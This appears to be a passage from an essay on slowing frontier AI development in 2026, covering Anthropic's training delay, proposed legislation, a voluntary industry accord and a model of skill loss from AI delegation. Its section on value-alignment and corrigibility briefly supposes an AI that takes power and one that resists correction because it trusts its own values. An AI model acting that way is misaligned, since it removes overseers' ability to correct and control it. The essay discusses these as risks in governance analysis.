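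In September, Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement between the major laboratories, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News reports that the company is moving well over a hundred people to safety, security and related work, and that smaller research projects are continuing, which will make up some of the lost time. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay did not follow a particular incident. Anthropic has promised to extend the delay if progress on security is unsatisfactory in January, so outsiders can see whether the company restarts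 on schedule and what proof of readiness it offers.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This supports the determinist claim that when one developer delays, others proceed, but all four models came out before Anthropic announced its delay, so they aren't evidence that the delay made Google speed up.

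### A speed limit and a voluntary accord

Amodei's second essay also proposes legislation that would require risk assessments before training, independent testing with government power to block unsafe models, and outside evaluators working inside companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, except for safety work.

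Suppose each new model takes 90 days to build and all progress stops during the wait. A 14-day wait cuts output from about four models a year to three and a half, and a 90-day wait cuts it to two. If AI cut the building time to ten days, developers could produce 36 models a year without a wait, about 15 with a 14-day wait and fewer than four with a 90-day wait. The longer wait would matter most in a runaway acceleration. In practice, developers could keep working with older models during the wait, so the effect would be smaller.

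Some critics think this is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control, while Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, Anthropic encourages others to race. Amodei replies that good practices spread too, because other companies often take an interest in a practice when recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. If so, a company can influence its rivals' systems without slowing anyone down, although thezvi considers the practices themselves inadequate.

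Other critics worry about who would gain power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the regulators, and that the largest companies would end up writing the rules. Antitrust law may also make it risky for competitors to agree to slow down, and *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) offers legal advice on limiting that risk. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Both concerns are reasonable, because an agreement that keeps out reckless newcomers can also keep out careful ones.

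So far the US government has preferred voluntary measures. Six companies signed the White House accord of 29 September, which commits them to internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and a board committee. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to apply to the wider industry. If each signatory had an independent 80% chance of keeping a burdensome promise, the chance that all six would keep it would be only 26%.

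On 3 December the companies added deadlines to the accord, agreeing to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It is too early to say whether the accord has changed the course of AI development. If an auditor's report led a company to withdraw a model it wanted to release, that would be good evidence that it had.

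### Choosing what to do early

Slowing everything equally may not make the outcome safer. In the earlier race between moral concern and catastrophe, halving both the speed of selection and the yearly risk leaves the odds unchanged, but halving only the risk raises the lowest chance of success from 10% to 32%. A slowdown therefore helps most if safety research, inspection or public debate continues at full speed.

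Another option is to develop protective technology first. OpenAI's agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's programmers had fixed the cause in February without realising that it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version, so users remained exposed. They released one after OpenAI reported the flaw. This kind of protection doesn't require rivals to hold back, but a system that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so it matters which group learns about them first.

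Developers can also choose what AI systems are like. The Forethought essay distinguishes value-alignment, corrigibility and control. Value-alignment means that a system wants to do good, corrigibility means that it lets people correct it, and control means that it is prevented from doing harm even if it tries. MacAskill thinks value-alignment deserves more attention because it could still help if the other two failed. For example, an AI that took power but cared somewhat about people might leave them a flourishing society on Earth. Both value-alignment and corrigibility carry risks, however, because a system confident in its own values may resist correction and a fully corrigible one may serve a tyrant.

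MacAskill would like AI systems to be morally uncertain and good at improving their views, since they might then correct their own mistakes. He doubts companies will build such systems, because customers want predictable answers and companies want to avoid controversy.

MacAskill also recommends commitments that expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that laws should lapse after 19 years so that past generations could not bind later ones. Intelsat, the international satellite project, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Countries started negotiating permanent agreements five years later. MacAskill suggests using this approach for the rights of AI systems and the ownership of resources in space, where nobody yet knows the right answer.

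Expiry dates on AI limits also carry risks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. If they had let it lapse, states might have started preparing weapons before it ended. A temporary limit on AI could create the same incentive to prepare early, and whoever had become strongest by the renewal date could dictate the new terms. Calendar time may also be the wrong way to measure how long a law should last. For AI systems that think a hundred times faster than people, a 20-year law would last the equivalent of 2,000 years, so MacAskill mentions laws that expire after a certain amount of computation.

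How much each choice matters depends on whether values eventually converge on moral concern.

| Early choice | If values converge anyway | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Helps if it reduces danger more than it delays convergence | Gives people longer to influence which values win |
| Develop protection first | Improves the chance of surviving until convergence | Improves survival, but may protect bad values too |
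| Choose AI systems' character | Affects survival and how systems treat others in the meantime | May determine the final outcome |
| Make commitments expire | Limits how long a bad arrangement delays convergence | Keeps mistakes correctable, but reopens the contest for power |
| Choose who settles space, and with what values | Affects what happens before convergence | May determine what most of the universe is for |

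Convergence might also depend on conditions that people can protect, such as free debate and a balance of power. Commitments that expire would then be particularly valuable, because they keep one group's early views from ending the debate. But if competition pushes systems towards selfishness, as Hendrycks fears, a limit that expires could let that process restart.

### Keeping the ability to choose

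Commitments that expire assume that people will still be able to judge them when they come up for renewal. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how relying on AI could erode that kind of ability. A person faces many similar tasks and delegates a share p of them to an AI system. The person's skill θ runs from 0 to 1, and the AI's skill is fixed at a. Skill and delegation change according to

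dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

Practice raises a person's skill, and delegating tasks to AI lowers it at a rate set by Δ. The person delegates more whenever the AI performs better than they would alone, and κ sets how quickly they adjust. If the share of tasks delegated, p, stayed fixed, skill would settle at the same level regardless of where it started. For example, with Δ = 2 and p = 0.3, it would settle at 0.54.

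When people adjust how much they delegate to AI based on their results, they end up either fully skilled and independent or unskilled and completely dependent. With the paper's default settings (a = 0.5, Δ = 2, κ = 3), someone with a skill of 0.4 who starts by delegating 20% of tasks becomes independent, while someone who starts at 30% becomes dependent. If the AI's skill rises to 0.6, the person who started at 20% also becomes dependent. AI improves everyone's results at first, so nobody has an obvious reason to stop delegating.

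Huang and Vishnoi have not fitted the model to real behaviour. It describes a single learner, whereas a society can pay some people to keep practising and teach others. It also assumes that a person who always works alone eventually outperforms the AI, which may not be true of future systems. Finally, it requires somebody to score each task, but nobody can score a decision about the far future for centuries. People who made such decisions badly with AI might therefore see no evidence that they should rely on it less.

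MacAskill thinks society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much, because of distrust, bureaucracy or the speed of events. Both could happen at once if officials refuse AI advice on major decisions while their junior staff delegate to AI the routine work that once taught people how to make such decisions.

A 90-day wait before a new model helps build the next one is useful only if somebody can still understand what the model does. Huang and Vishnoi suggest measuring people's skill with randomly chosen tasks that they do without AI. Developers could test their safety staff this way and publish the results, which would show whether the people responsible for stopping a dangerous model could still recognise one.
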